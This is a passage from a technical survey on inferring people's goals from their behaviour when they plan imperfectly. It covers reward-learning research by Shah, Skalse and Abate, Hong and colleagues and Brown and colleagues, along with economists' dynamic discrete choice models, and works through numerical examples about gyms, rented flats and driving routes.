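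Some assumptions are unavoidable, so the practical question is whether a few weak ones are enough. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student may have underestimated the work, or may have overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. The usual noise models cannot distinguish between these explanations.

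Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in all similar tasks. A single model of the person's planning must then fit their behaviour in many tasks, which narrows the possibilities but does not rule out a person who always minimises the reward. They therefore also assume either that the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

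They represent the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and returns the probability of each action. Its layers approximate the Bellman calculation. Because the researchers can calculate how a small change in the network or the rewards would alter the predicted actions, they can fit the planner with the rewards fixed, fit the rewards with the planner fixed, or fit both together.

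When some rewards were known, they trained the planner on 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then used it to infer the rewards in another 1,000. When no rewards were known, they first trained the planner to imitate an optimal one in 7,000 simulated tasks, then fitted the planner and the rewards together to 8,000 demonstrations. The planner therefore started out optimal and moved away from optimal behaviour only to fit the demonstrations.

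The demonstrators were all simulated. They moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties, and each move could slip sideways. One demonstrator was optimal. The other five were a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated one, one that saw only nearby rewards, one that was overconfident about where each move would lead, and one that was underconfident. Shah and colleagues also tested a version of each that made Boltzmann errors. They scored each method by how much true reward a perfect planner would earn using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The first two columns of figures below are averages, one for the six demonstrators that made Boltzmann errors and one for the six that didn't.

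| Planner used for inference | No random errors | Random errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network fitted with the rewards, starting from optimal | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Network fitted with the rewards, no optimal start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
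| Exact planner, no network | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

On average, both ways of learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions, but systematic bias explains less of the improvement than this result suggests. When demonstrators made no random errors, learning their biases was hardly better than assuming they were optimal. Shah and colleagues think this is because a biased demonstrator usually still reaches the best square, and knowing where that square is is enough to get most of the reward.

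Training the planner on known rewards helped most clearly with hyperbolic discounters who also made random errors. For the naive discounter, this method scored 98.5 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for the Boltzmann assumption. Learning the planner without known rewards scored 75.8 per cent, no better than the Boltzmann assumption. Knowing what people wanted in some tasks was therefore much more useful here than assuming they were close to optimal.

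The row with no optimal start illustrates the impossibility result. These networks recovered almost nothing of what the demonstrators wanted, yet they predicted the demonstrators' actions best. After the researchers moved the walls, the networks with no optimal start correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6 per cent for those that started out optimal. Choosing between the two methods by predictive accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the one whose inferred rewards were useless.

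Shah and colleagues found some benefit from learning biases, but concluded that the inaccuracy of the neural network outweighed it. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner scored 98.1 per cent and the learned planners scored 86.9 and 88.5. However, the exact planner did very badly when demonstrators made random errors, which partly qualifies this conclusion. Better networks should reduce the inaccuracy, but they would not remove the need for assumptions. The strongest assumption is that a person plans in the same way in every task, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks. Learning from 8,000 demonstrations is also impractical, because few people will ever provide that many.

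### How economists separate goals from beliefs

Economists have faced a similar problem since the 1980s. *Dynamic discrete choice* models describe people who choose repeatedly among a few options and care about the future. A classic example is John Rust's 1987 study of how the head of maintenance at a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. The aim is to infer what the person wants, what they believe will happen and how much they discount the future, and so predict what they would do if, for example, engines became more expensive.

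Suppose an engine can be in one of ten mileage bands, and each month the manager either replaces it or keeps it. The manager's behaviour gives the researcher ten numbers, the probability of replacement in each band. But there are 201 unknowns. Twenty are rewards, one for each action in each band. Another 180 describe the manager's beliefs about which band will come next, with nine probabilities for each of the 20 combinations of action and band. The last is the discount factor.

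*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the assumptions economists use to reduce the number of unknowns. One is *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match what really happens, so researchers can estimate all 180 probabilities from mileage records. Researchers often fix the discount factor in advance, which leaves 20 unknown rewards. They may then treat the reward for one action in each state as known, for example by assuming they know the cost of a new engine. This leaves ten unknown rewards and ten observed probabilities, so there is exactly one solution.

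The planner is also fixed. As in Rust's original model, the person chooses optimally, and hidden shocks account for any apparent randomness. Economists avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming that people do not make mistakes. This risks misreading mistakes as preferences, as when the observer in the push example overlooked a false belief and inferred a dislike of effort.

Assuming the wrong reward for the known action can be just as misleading, and a good fit does not reveal the error. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. This reproduces the behaviour perfectly and makes it optimal, because the future then has no influence on the choice. This model is the economists' version of the greedy maximiser, and it can give wrong predictions when the environment changes.

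Sometimes a good assumption comes from the situation itself. In a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, Peter Lee and colleagues assumed that someone who gives up on a story gets zero reward from it, then and afterwards. This is much more plausible than setting a reward to zero arbitrarily, and it lets the researchers separate a reader's enjoyment of an episode from their hopes for the next one.

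Economists can also start from known rewards and infer people's beliefs. Axel Anderson and colleagues (2025) did this with professional tennis players, assuming, reasonably, that winning a game is worth 1 to them and losing it 0. Given these rewards, the players' choice of where to serve reveals what they believe about their chances. The researchers attribute the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. Shah and colleagues use the same idea in their known tasks, as do Reddy and colleagues in their training tasks.

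Watching people in several environments can help too. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can determine the rewards up to a constant. However, their proof assumes the planner is known. If the planner could be anything, it could also behave differently in each environment, and the impossibility result would apply again.

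The economists' assumptions do sometimes pass a serious test. In 2006 Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted a model to Mexican families who were not receiving a school subsidy, and it accurately predicted how the subsidy changed the behaviour of families who did receive it. This is good evidence that the model captured what mattered to those families' decisions about school, but weaker evidence about what they wanted, because other combinations of goals and beliefs might have predicted the same change. Rawat and Rust report that relatively little work has yet been done on people who are not fully rational, or on whether their mistakes come from poor planning or from false beliefs.

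### Knowing the bias is not always enough

An observer who knows exactly how a person plans may still be unable to work out what would be best for them. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* for people whose discount factor is not constant, such as the impatient people who set out for a larger reward and settled for a smaller one.

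In their example, a person can go home or buy a gym membership, which has a reward of −1. At the gym, they can go home for a reward of 0, or exercise for −16 and then enjoy the benefits for 30. The person divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, buying the membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. But once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

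This person's behaviour depends on how they deal with the conflict. A naive planner buys the membership and then goes home, while a sophisticated planner foresees this and doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate add a resolute planner, who sticks to the original plan and exercises. All three would behave identically with a constant discount factor, the only kind of discounting that never produces such reversals.

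Under a second set of rewards, buying the membership is a pleasure worth 14, and everything the person can do on arriving at the gym is 30 points worse than before. Going home is now worth −30 and exercising −46, while the later benefits are still worth 30. At the start, buying and exercising is worth 14 − 46/2 + 30/3 = 1, as before. At the gym, exercising is still 1 point worse than going home. The naive and sophisticated planners therefore behave as they did under the original rewards, and would do so even if they made Boltzmann errors.

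But a machine designed to help this person would probably count all moments equally. Under the original rewards, buying and exercising gives a total of −1 − 16 + 30 = 13, so the machine should encourage the person to go to the gym. Under the new rewards, the total is 14 − 46 + 30 = −2, so it should encourage them to stay away. An observer who knew exactly how the person discounts could watch them in this situation forever and still not know which advice is right.

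Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in a wide class of tasks, those that always end after a limited number of steps and in which the person has some influence over which state comes next. If the person and the machine discount a reward one step away by different amounts, then for any true reward function there is another that produces exactly the same behaviour in the person but a different best policy for the machine. This holds for all three kinds of planner. If the person and the machine agree about the first step but differ later, the same thing still happens in some tasks.

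This conclusion is more pessimistic than that of Chan and colleagues, who found that a known bias, such as hyperbolic discounting, can reveal more about a person's rewards than rational behaviour does. The two results are compatible because Chan and colleagues' observer chose from a limited set of reward functions, while Skalse and Abate allow every possible one. In the gym example, this person's behaviour fits both sets of rewards equally well. Most people would still reject the second set at once, because they know that people in general rarely buy a membership for the pleasure of paying.

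## How accurate must the model of the person be?

Even an observer who knew exactly how someone discounts the future could give them bad advice about joining a gym. Real observers also have to rely on a model of people that is at least slightly wrong. If small errors in the model always led to small errors in the inferred reward, each advance in psychology would make the inferences better. Otherwise, improving the model would not guarantee better inferences unless the model became perfect.

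Researchers have proved results that support both possibilities, using different definitions of a small error and different assumptions about which reward functions a person can have.

### An error in the worst possible place

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the error in a human model by its *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the person's real behaviour. If the person takes action a with probability p(a) and the model predicts q(a), then

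KL = sum over actions of [ p(a) × log(p(a)/q(a)) ]

This is zero if the predictions are exactly right. If a driver takes route A on 76.9 per cent of trips and the model predicts 73.1 per cent, the value is about 0.0037.

Write θ for the numbers that determine the reward function, θ* for their true values, and θ̂ for the values that make the recorded actions most probable under the observer's model. The first theorem is about actions on a continuous scale, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. Take any such task, any human model, any set of recorded actions and any ε above zero. There is then a possible person for whom every recorded action was the single most likely one, and for whom

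KL < ε in every state and under every reward function

but

‖θ̂ − θ*‖² > ½ × the largest ‖θ − θ′‖² between any two candidates

where the double bars stand for ordinary distance. The model is almost perfect everywhere, and the estimate is still badly wrong. The ½ is slightly too large. If the candidates run from 0 to 1 and the estimate is 0.5, the squared error cannot exceed a quarter of the squared range. A constant of ¼ would be safe, and it makes the same point.

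To see how the proof works, suppose that people turn a dial to a setting between 0 and 1, and that the record contains one setting, 0.7312. Hong and colleagues construct a person who behaves exactly as the model predicts, except that under one particular reward function, θ*, they are unusually likely to choose settings extremely close to 0.7312. This range is so narrow that the person still almost never chooses a setting in it, which keeps the KL divergence tiny. An observer who knew about this quirk would infer θ* from the record, but one who doesn't know about it will rely on the model's estimate. Since θ* could be any candidate, Hong and colleagues choose one far from that estimate.

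A real person is unlikely to have a quirk exactly where the data happened to fall. If this person used the dial again, the new setting would almost certainly fall outside the narrow range. So although the theorem shows that a small KL divergence is not enough for a guarantee, it gives little reason to expect such failures in practice.

### When a small error stays small

The second theorem adds an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. For some number c above zero, every action a in every state s must satisfy

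log p(a | s, θ′) ≤ log p(a | s, θ) + slope × (θ′ − θ) − (c/2) × ‖θ′ − θ‖²

and the same must hold for the observer's model. In other words, as θ changes, the log-probability of each action follows a curve that bends downwards at least as sharply as c requires, so it has at most one peak. Hong and colleagues then prove that

average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL

The left side averages over the datasets the person might produce. The right side uses only the true reward function and averages over the states the person visits.

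With unlimited data, each candidate θ has a score, the average of −log q(a), which measures how surprising the person's actions are under the model. No candidate can score below the person's own unpredictability, and θ* scores above that limit by exactly the KL divergence, so the best-fitting candidate, θ̂, can score lower than θ* by at most the KL divergence. The score also curves upwards by at least c around its lowest point, so if θ* is at distance d from θ̂, it must score at least cd²/2 higher. Therefore d² is at most 2 × KL/c.

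The driver example shows that the theorem's bound can be close to the actual error. Let θ be how much more route A is worth than route B, and suppose its true value is 1. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that the driver takes route A on 73.1 per cent of trips. Out of habit, the driver acts as if A were worth 0.2 more than it is, and takes it on 76.9 per cent. The observer therefore infers θ = 1.2, a squared error of 0.04. If the observer considers only values between −1.2 and 1.2, c is about 0.16 and the theorem's upper bound on the squared error is 0.046.

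If θ could be anything between −5 and 5, c falls to about 0.0055 and the limit rises to 1.35, although the actual error is still 0.04. The driver nearly always takes the same route when θ is at either end of this range, so the guarantee is useful only if the person's choices are noisy enough to reveal how much they care.

Log-concavity can also fail for ordinary behaviour. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. As θ increases, the probability of going up falls and then rises again, which a log-concave function cannot do.

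They also work out how large the KL divergence can get when a person's only flaw is the wrong discount factor. If γ₁ is the person's factor and γ₂ the model's, then

KL ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / [ (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂) ]

This limit shrinks to zero as the two discount factors approach each other, but it can be very large for patient people. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, it is 320, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. A similar formula, with (1 − γ)² in the denominator, covers false beliefs about the dynamics.

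### Grids, landers and ten people

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in tasks where they knew the true reward. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could walk to a goal worth 3 or stop at a waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. Moves went in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. The person either underestimated how often this happened or discounted the future too heavily. The observer inferred the value of the goal using a model that assumed the person was noisily optimal, with correct beliefs and the correct discount factor.

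Small divergences between model and behaviour produced small errors in the inferred value, and the errors grew more slowly than the divergence. In one grid, the reward error rose especially fast as the person's belief became more inaccurate, but so did the KL divergence. The divergence therefore predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did.

The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, where the unknown was the horizontal position of the landing pad. Some simulated players misjudged the strength of the sideways thrusters. Others were still learning the game, which the researchers simulated by stopping a program's training early.

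Ten people then played a version with simpler controls. The researchers pooled the recordings and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to compensate too little for gravity, and often crashed before reaching a pad off to one side. The observer's model followed the imitation network with probability α and a near-optimal player the rest of the time. Both the divergence and the reward error fell as α increased, and there was no sign that a nearly correct model could produce a terrible estimate.

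This is encouraging evidence about real mistakes, but the test was easy. The observer had to infer only one number, and the model improved by moving straight towards the correct answer, which researchers can arrange only if they already know that answer. Pooling the players also removed the differences between them.

### Guarantees for every reward function

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) look for guarantees that hold whatever the person wants. They treat a human model as a function f that turns any reward function into a policy. The person, whose true reward function is R*, follows a different function, g. An observer with unlimited data sees the policy g(R*) and looks for a reward function R̂ that explains it under f, so that f(R̂) = g(R*). The model f is *robust* to this misspecification if R̂ is always equivalent to R*.

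Skalse and Abate consider two meanings of "equivalent". The weaker requires the two reward functions to have the same optimal policies. The stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if a machine has to choose between imperfect options.

| Assumed model | Same optimal policies guaranteed | Same ranking of all policies guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Never | Never |
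| Boltzmann | If the person can take any action but takes the best ones most often in every state | Only if the sole error is in β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Under a condition with no simple description | Only if the sole error is in the weight on randomness |

The optimality model treats every action as evidence of what is best, so it cannot accommodate any departure from its assumptions. The Boltzmann model tolerates much larger departures. Suppose a driver takes the best of three routes on 50 per cent of trips and the others on 30 and 20 per cent, for reasons unrelated to how good they are. The observer will misjudge how much better one route is than another but still identify the best one, because the driver takes it most often. This does not hold for systematic mistakes such as the impatient person's, because in some states that person usually takes the worse action.

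A wrong β is harmless here because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards, not their ranking of the policies. This result assumes one β for all the data, so it does not apply when an observer pools data from careful and careless people.

None of the three models has either guarantee if the discount factor or the dynamics are wrong. In 2023, Skalse and Abate supposed that nearly correct values would still give a similar ranking, and left the question for later work. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this can be false.

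That paper needed a way to measure how different two reward functions are, and ordinary distance can mislead. Rewards of −1 and −100 per minute of driving are far apart but favour the same routes. Rewards of −0.01 and +0.01 are close together but favour opposite ones. Skalse and Abate therefore use a measure called the *STARC distance*. Start with all the functions that potential shaping or redistribution can produce from a given reward function, and pick the one with the smallest numbers, in the sense of the lowest sum of squares. Then rescale it to a standard size. If s(R) is the result, the distance is

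d(R₁, R₂) = ½ × ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

A distance of 0 means the two functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so an inference with an error of 0.5 may be no better than a random guess. If a machine switches to a policy that R₂ ranks at least as highly as the old one, the loss under R₁, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance d.

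A model f is then *ε-robust* to g if four conditions hold:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
3. The model f can produce every policy that g can produce.
4. The functions f and g are different.

The first condition matters most. The second requires the model to work when it is correct, and the third ensures that the observer never sees behaviour that is impossible under the model.

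### A discount rate that is slightly wrong

Suppose a person rents flat A and each month can either stay or move permanently to flat B. An observer assumes the person's monthly discount factor is 0.99, but it is 0.95. Add to the inferred reward a potential-shaping term built for a factor of 0.99, with a potential of K in A and 0 in B. Staying in A changes the reward by 0.99K − K = −0.01K each month. Moving changes it by −K once, and the reward in B stays the same.

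If K is £10,000, this is like adding £100 a month to the rent on A and charging £10,000 for moving out.

| Total effect of the added term | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A for good | −0.01K/0.01 = −K | −0.01K/0.05 = −0.2K |
| Move to B now | −K | −K |

At 0.99 the two charges cancel, so the added term changes no choice, and the observer cannot tell whether it belongs in the reward function, however long they watch. At 0.95 the term makes staying in A worth 0.8K more than moving, which is £8,000 here. If moving would otherwise be better by £5,000, a machine that plans with the correct factor of 0.95 will advise the person to stay. K can be any size, positive or negative, so it can outweigh everything else in the reward function.

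Reducing the error in the discount factor doesn't solve the problem, because a larger K can make up for it. Skalse and Abate prove that if the two factors differ at all and the person's actions affect what happens next, no STARC distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed. This applies to every model that is unaffected by potential shaping, including the optimal, Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models.

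False beliefs about the dynamics cause the same problem through redistribution. For the cyclist at the traffic light, an error of one percentage point in the probability of green is enough. A reward of −96 on green and 104 on red averages 4 if the light is green half the time, but only 2 if it is green 51 per cent of the time. The quiet route is worth 3, so the error changes which route is better.

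Using the reward in the same setting can hide the error. Suppose the machine advises the same renter about the same two flats, and also plans with the wrong factor of 0.99. Under a Boltzmann model fitted to unlimited data, the action it considers best is the one the person takes most often, which is also the best action for the person, so the two mistakes cancel. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a longer account of this work, similarly finds that even with a correct model, the ambiguity of the reward is harmless in the original environment but prevents any guarantee in a new one. An inferred reward would be most useful in a new environment, because in the original one the machine could simply copy the person's usual choices.

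Skalse and Abate also prove that every continuous model, including the Boltzmann model, can fail after an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy. For example, if two routes differ by one minute and β = 1, a driver with a reward of −0.01 per minute takes the faster route on 50.25 per cent of trips, and a driver with a reward of +0.01 per minute takes it on 49.75 per cent. The two drivers have opposite preferences, but how often they take the faster route differs by only half a percentage point.

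If β is known, this matters less, because both drivers are nearly indifferent and lose almost nothing by following bad advice. The STARC distance does not reflect this, because it rescales all rewards to the same size. But if β is unknown, a driver who chooses almost at random may care a great deal about the time but choose carelessly.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from which reward functions the observer considers. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function best fits the person's behaviour and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues leave strong log-concavity largely unexamined.

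Strong log-concavity requires different reward functions to produce different behaviour. If two reward functions produced identical behaviour, the log-probability of each action would still have to curve downwards between them, so every action would be more probable under the reward function midway between them than under either of the two. This is impossible because the probabilities must add up to 1. The assumption therefore excludes every pair of reward functions that differ only by shaping, which are the pairs Skalse and Abate use in their proof about discounting.

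In the example of the two flats, suppose the observer knows that there are no hidden charges, and that the only unknown is b, the monthly benefit of living in B instead of A. The person likes B, discounts at 0.95 and follows the Boltzmann model, so moving now rather than next month is worth 0.95b to them. The observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and takes this value to be 0.99b̂, which makes the estimate b̂ about 4 per cent too low. When K was free to vary, the same wrong discount factor could reverse the advice.

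Even with one unknown, the error can be larger. If the person dislikes B, moving is a permanent loss, worth 19b at a factor of 0.95 and 99b̂ at 0.99. The estimated dislike is then only 19 per cent of the true one. It has the right sign, so the advice about these two flats is still correct, but a machine that weighed flat B against some other cost could easily make the wrong choice.

Hong and colleagues' guarantee covers one true reward function and averages over the datasets a person might produce. Skalse and Abate's definition considers every reward function, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to break it. They acknowledge that some of these pairs may be contrived, and that their framework can also be used with a smaller set of likely reward functions. For example, their result about discount factors no longer applies if rewards are nonzero for only one transition. But the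 smaller set has to contain the true reward function, and the person's behaviour cannot confirm that it does. A set that leaves out moving charges, for instance, would be wrong if the renter really faces one.

The choice of distance measure explains less of the conflict, although it can reverse a conclusion. If the observer assumes that β is 0.1 when it is really 1, every inferred reward is ten times too large. This is a large error under Hong and colleagues' measure but no error under Skalse and Abate's. Skalse and Abate's measure is better for a machine that serves one person, but not for one that has to weigh different people's wishes against each other.

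Together, the results favour human models with a few well-chosen unknowns. An observer who lets the reward for every transition vary freely is closer to Skalse and Abate's setting, where a more accurate discount factor does not protect against errors in the inferred reward.

### Options the person never considered

An observer with an accurate model of how people choose can still infer the wrong preferences if it is mistaken about which options they were choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger one in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

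The mistake comes from the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which sums over the options the observer thinks the person considered. Suppose a driver who dislikes long journeys knows two routes, which take 11 and 14 minutes, and takes the 11-minute one. The observer wrongly thinks the alternative was a 10-minute route. With β = 1, someone who loses 1 point per minute would choose the 11-minute route over the 10-minute one 27 per cent of the time, and someone who gains 1 point per minute would do so 73 per cent of the time. After five such trips, the observer's odds that the driver enjoys long journeys have risen by a factor of nearly 150.

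Adding the 14-minute route to the observer's list reverses the inference. A driver who dislikes long journeys would still choose the 11-minute route 27 per cent of the time, but one who enjoys them would now choose it only 5 per cent of the time.

Freedman and colleagues simulated five versions of this error in four grid worlds containing lava. A simulated person gave the best demonstration from their own set of options, and a robot interpreted it using a different set. *Regret* here is how much less reward the robot earned than a robot that knew the person's real options. Each row of the table summarises 24 cases.

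| Who has the best option in their set | Robot's set compared with the person's | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Smaller | 0.04 |
| Both | Larger | −0.04 |
| Both | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| Only the robot | Larger | 0.23 |
| Only the robot | Partly overlapping | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the error often made no difference to what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. In this situation, the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set, as it was for the driver, and the robot then learns the opposite of the truth.

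The first two rows mirror each other because, if the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the sets turns any loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is then zero, as long as each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. Real observers may not err equally often in both directions. For example, someone who lists every product on a shelf will overestimate what shoppers notice much more often than underestimate it.

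Freedman and colleagues drew most of their sets at random, but they also tested one realistic bias. A simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered a path that avoided all the lava but didn't reach the goal. The person therefore demonstrated a long route through some lava, and the robot's regret was 0.67.

They suggest that a robot should assume a large set of options when in doubt, because this makes the worst case less likely. A large set would have helped with the driver, but it misled the robot about the peanuts. The robot can sometimes detect that its set is wrong, because the person chooses something outside it. It can then fall back on a safe policy.

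### Demonstrators who are slightly mistaken

Another way to avoid comparing reward functions is to measure how well a machine performs when it uses the inferred one. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their observer chooses which of several environments to watch an expert in, and tries to infer a reward function that works in all of them. For their main results, they assume that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model with a known β, that the observer knows the dynamics, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

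In an appendix, they relax the assumption about the expert, who now acts as if the reward weights were slightly different from the true ones. Let ε be the most that this mistake costs the expert in any of the environments, judged by the true reward. With high probability, once the observer has enough data,

machine's loss in each environment ≤ constant × (estimation error + ε)

The estimation error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. But ε remains however many demonstrations the observer collects, so the machine ends up about as good as the expert. In an environment outside the original set, the machine may incur a further loss from parts of the reward that no demonstration revealed.

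A wrong β fits this description, because it is equivalent to multiplying all the weights by the same number. Its cost is at most

ε ≤ (true β / assumed β − 1)² × a constant that depends on the task

so halving the mismatch cuts this limit to a quarter. Skalse and Abate found that a wrong β costs nothing, but Villin and colleagues' machine deliberately acts with some randomness, and the scale of the rewards determines how much.

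The word "slightly" is doing a lot of work. The proof requires the expert's weights to be within 1/R of the true ones, where

R = β × (largest size of the features) × H(H + 1)

and H is the number of steps in the task. With β = 1, features of size at most 1 and a task of ten steps, R is 110, so the expert's weights can be off by only 0.009. If the true weights have a total size of 1, the observer's β has to be correct to within about 1 per cent. The experiments do not test whether larger mistakes are also harmless, because the simulated experts followed the assumed model exactly.

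The expert must also behave as if they had the same slightly wrong weights in every environment. The renter with the wrong discount factor does not do this. To explain the renter's behaviour with a factor of 0.99, the observer had to multiply the value of flat B by 0.96 if the renter liked it and by 0.19 if they didn't, and flats with different leases would need different multipliers.

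## What can be learned when no model of people's mistakes is trusted?

A formula can describe the renter's mistake, but people surely make other mistakes that nobody has yet formalised. Some methods therefore avoid describing how people go wrong. Behaviour alone cannot separate goals from flaws, so these methods still need information from outside the demonstrations, such as a ranking of the demonstrations, a limit on how far each demonstrator fell short, or answers to well-chosen questions.

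### Learning from which attempt was better

People who cannot do a task well can often tell which of two attempts went better. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces T-REX, a method that learns a reward from such rankings. A neural network gives each state a reward, and an attempt's score is the sum of the rewards of the states it visits. Training adjusts the network to make the known ranking as probable as possible under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, applied to pairs of attempts with their scores as the values. A reinforcement learning program then searches for the behaviour with the highest learned reward.

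Suppose four routes to work take 10, 11, 12 and 14 minutes. A driver who doesn't know the 10-minute route tries each of the others once and averages 12.3 minutes. Choosing at random among all four would average 11.75 minutes, so a maximum-entropy observer has to infer that the driver prefers longer journeys.

Suppose the driver also ranks the three trips, with the shortest as the best. If each minute subtracts 1 point from a trip's score, the formula gives the three comparisons probabilities of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, which multiply to 0.61. If each minute adds 1 point, the product is 0.0015. The observer infers that each minute lowers the score, and therefore that the 10-minute route is better than any trip the driver demonstrated.

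Here the formula describes how someone compares finished attempts, not how the demonstrator acted. The demonstrator's mistakes can be random or systematic, as long as the person ranking the attempts notices the harm those mistakes cause.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, with 12 demonstrations of each. The demonstrations came from programs that had only partly learned to play. The researchers ranked them by their true scores but hid the on-screen score from the network. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. In Breakout, it scored 221, while the best demonstration scored 32. These figures are for the best of three training runs.

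T-REX also worked well on a simulated one-legged robot. It travelled 15.1 units, compared with 3.7 for the best of nine poor demonstrations and 15.9 for a program trained on the true reward. It failed on a four-legged robot, travelling 7.3 units when the best demonstration had travelled 54.6.

When T-REX learned from recordings of novice human players, again ranked by true score, it beat the best human demonstration in three of five cases. The researchers also asked paid workers to watch pairs of videos of the programs playing and rank them. The majority was right on 59 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, but it scored almost nothing in the game where the workers' rankings were least accurate.

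### Rankings made with noise

Ranking demonstrations takes effort, but *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes a feedback loop that arises without it. Training raises scores most for the demonstrations that already happen to score highest, so an accidental ordering becomes permanent.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) proposed D-REX, a method that gets a ranking without asking anyone. D-REX first trains a network to copy the demonstrations. It then makes the network act at random for different fractions of the time, and ranks attempts with less randomness above attempts with more. T-REX learns a reward from this ranking. Features that become more common as the randomness increases are probably bad, and features that stay equally common probably don't matter.

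D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where the best demonstration won by 14 points and D-REX lost by an average of 9.5. D-REX's enormous score in Q*bert came from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

Brown and colleagues also proved a condition that guarantees a better result than the demonstrator's:

best possible return − demonstrator's return > policy error + 2 × (largest reward error) / (1 − γ)

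The policy error measures how far the learned policy's feature totals are from those of the best policy. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward estimate that is never wrong by more than 0.01 in any state, the last term is 2 points. The guarantee therefore applies only to demonstrators who fall more than 2 points short of the best policy. Poor demonstrators are easier to beat than good ones. Nobody can check the condition in practice because the largest reward error depends on the unknown true reward.

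D-REX replaces the human ranking with the assumption that noise makes behaviour worse. This is reasonable when the demonstrator's errors are random, but less so when they are systematic. For example, if a person walks to work by route A every day although route B is shorter, noise will sometimes send the policy trained to imitate them down route B, and D-REX will rank these shorter trips below the habitual ones. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also warns that performance may not fall steadily with noise in complex tasks.

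### When extrapolation fails

T-REX scored zero in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, two games in which the player explores a maze and has several aims at once. *SPLASH!* (2025) suggests that such failures happen because different sections of a long task are hard to compare. For example, it is hard to tell from a clip of someone opening a door and a clip of someone dodging an enemy which game was going better.

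*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) argues that ranking methods assume the data already contain near-optimal behaviour. The one-legged robot is a counterexample, because T-REX, a ranking method, came close to the best possible distance using demonstrations that covered less than a quarter of it.

A more serious problem is that a reward can rank every familiar attempt correctly and still be wrong about unfamiliar ones. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained rewards on 52,326 comparisons in each of three simulated tasks, then trained robots to maximise them.

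| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

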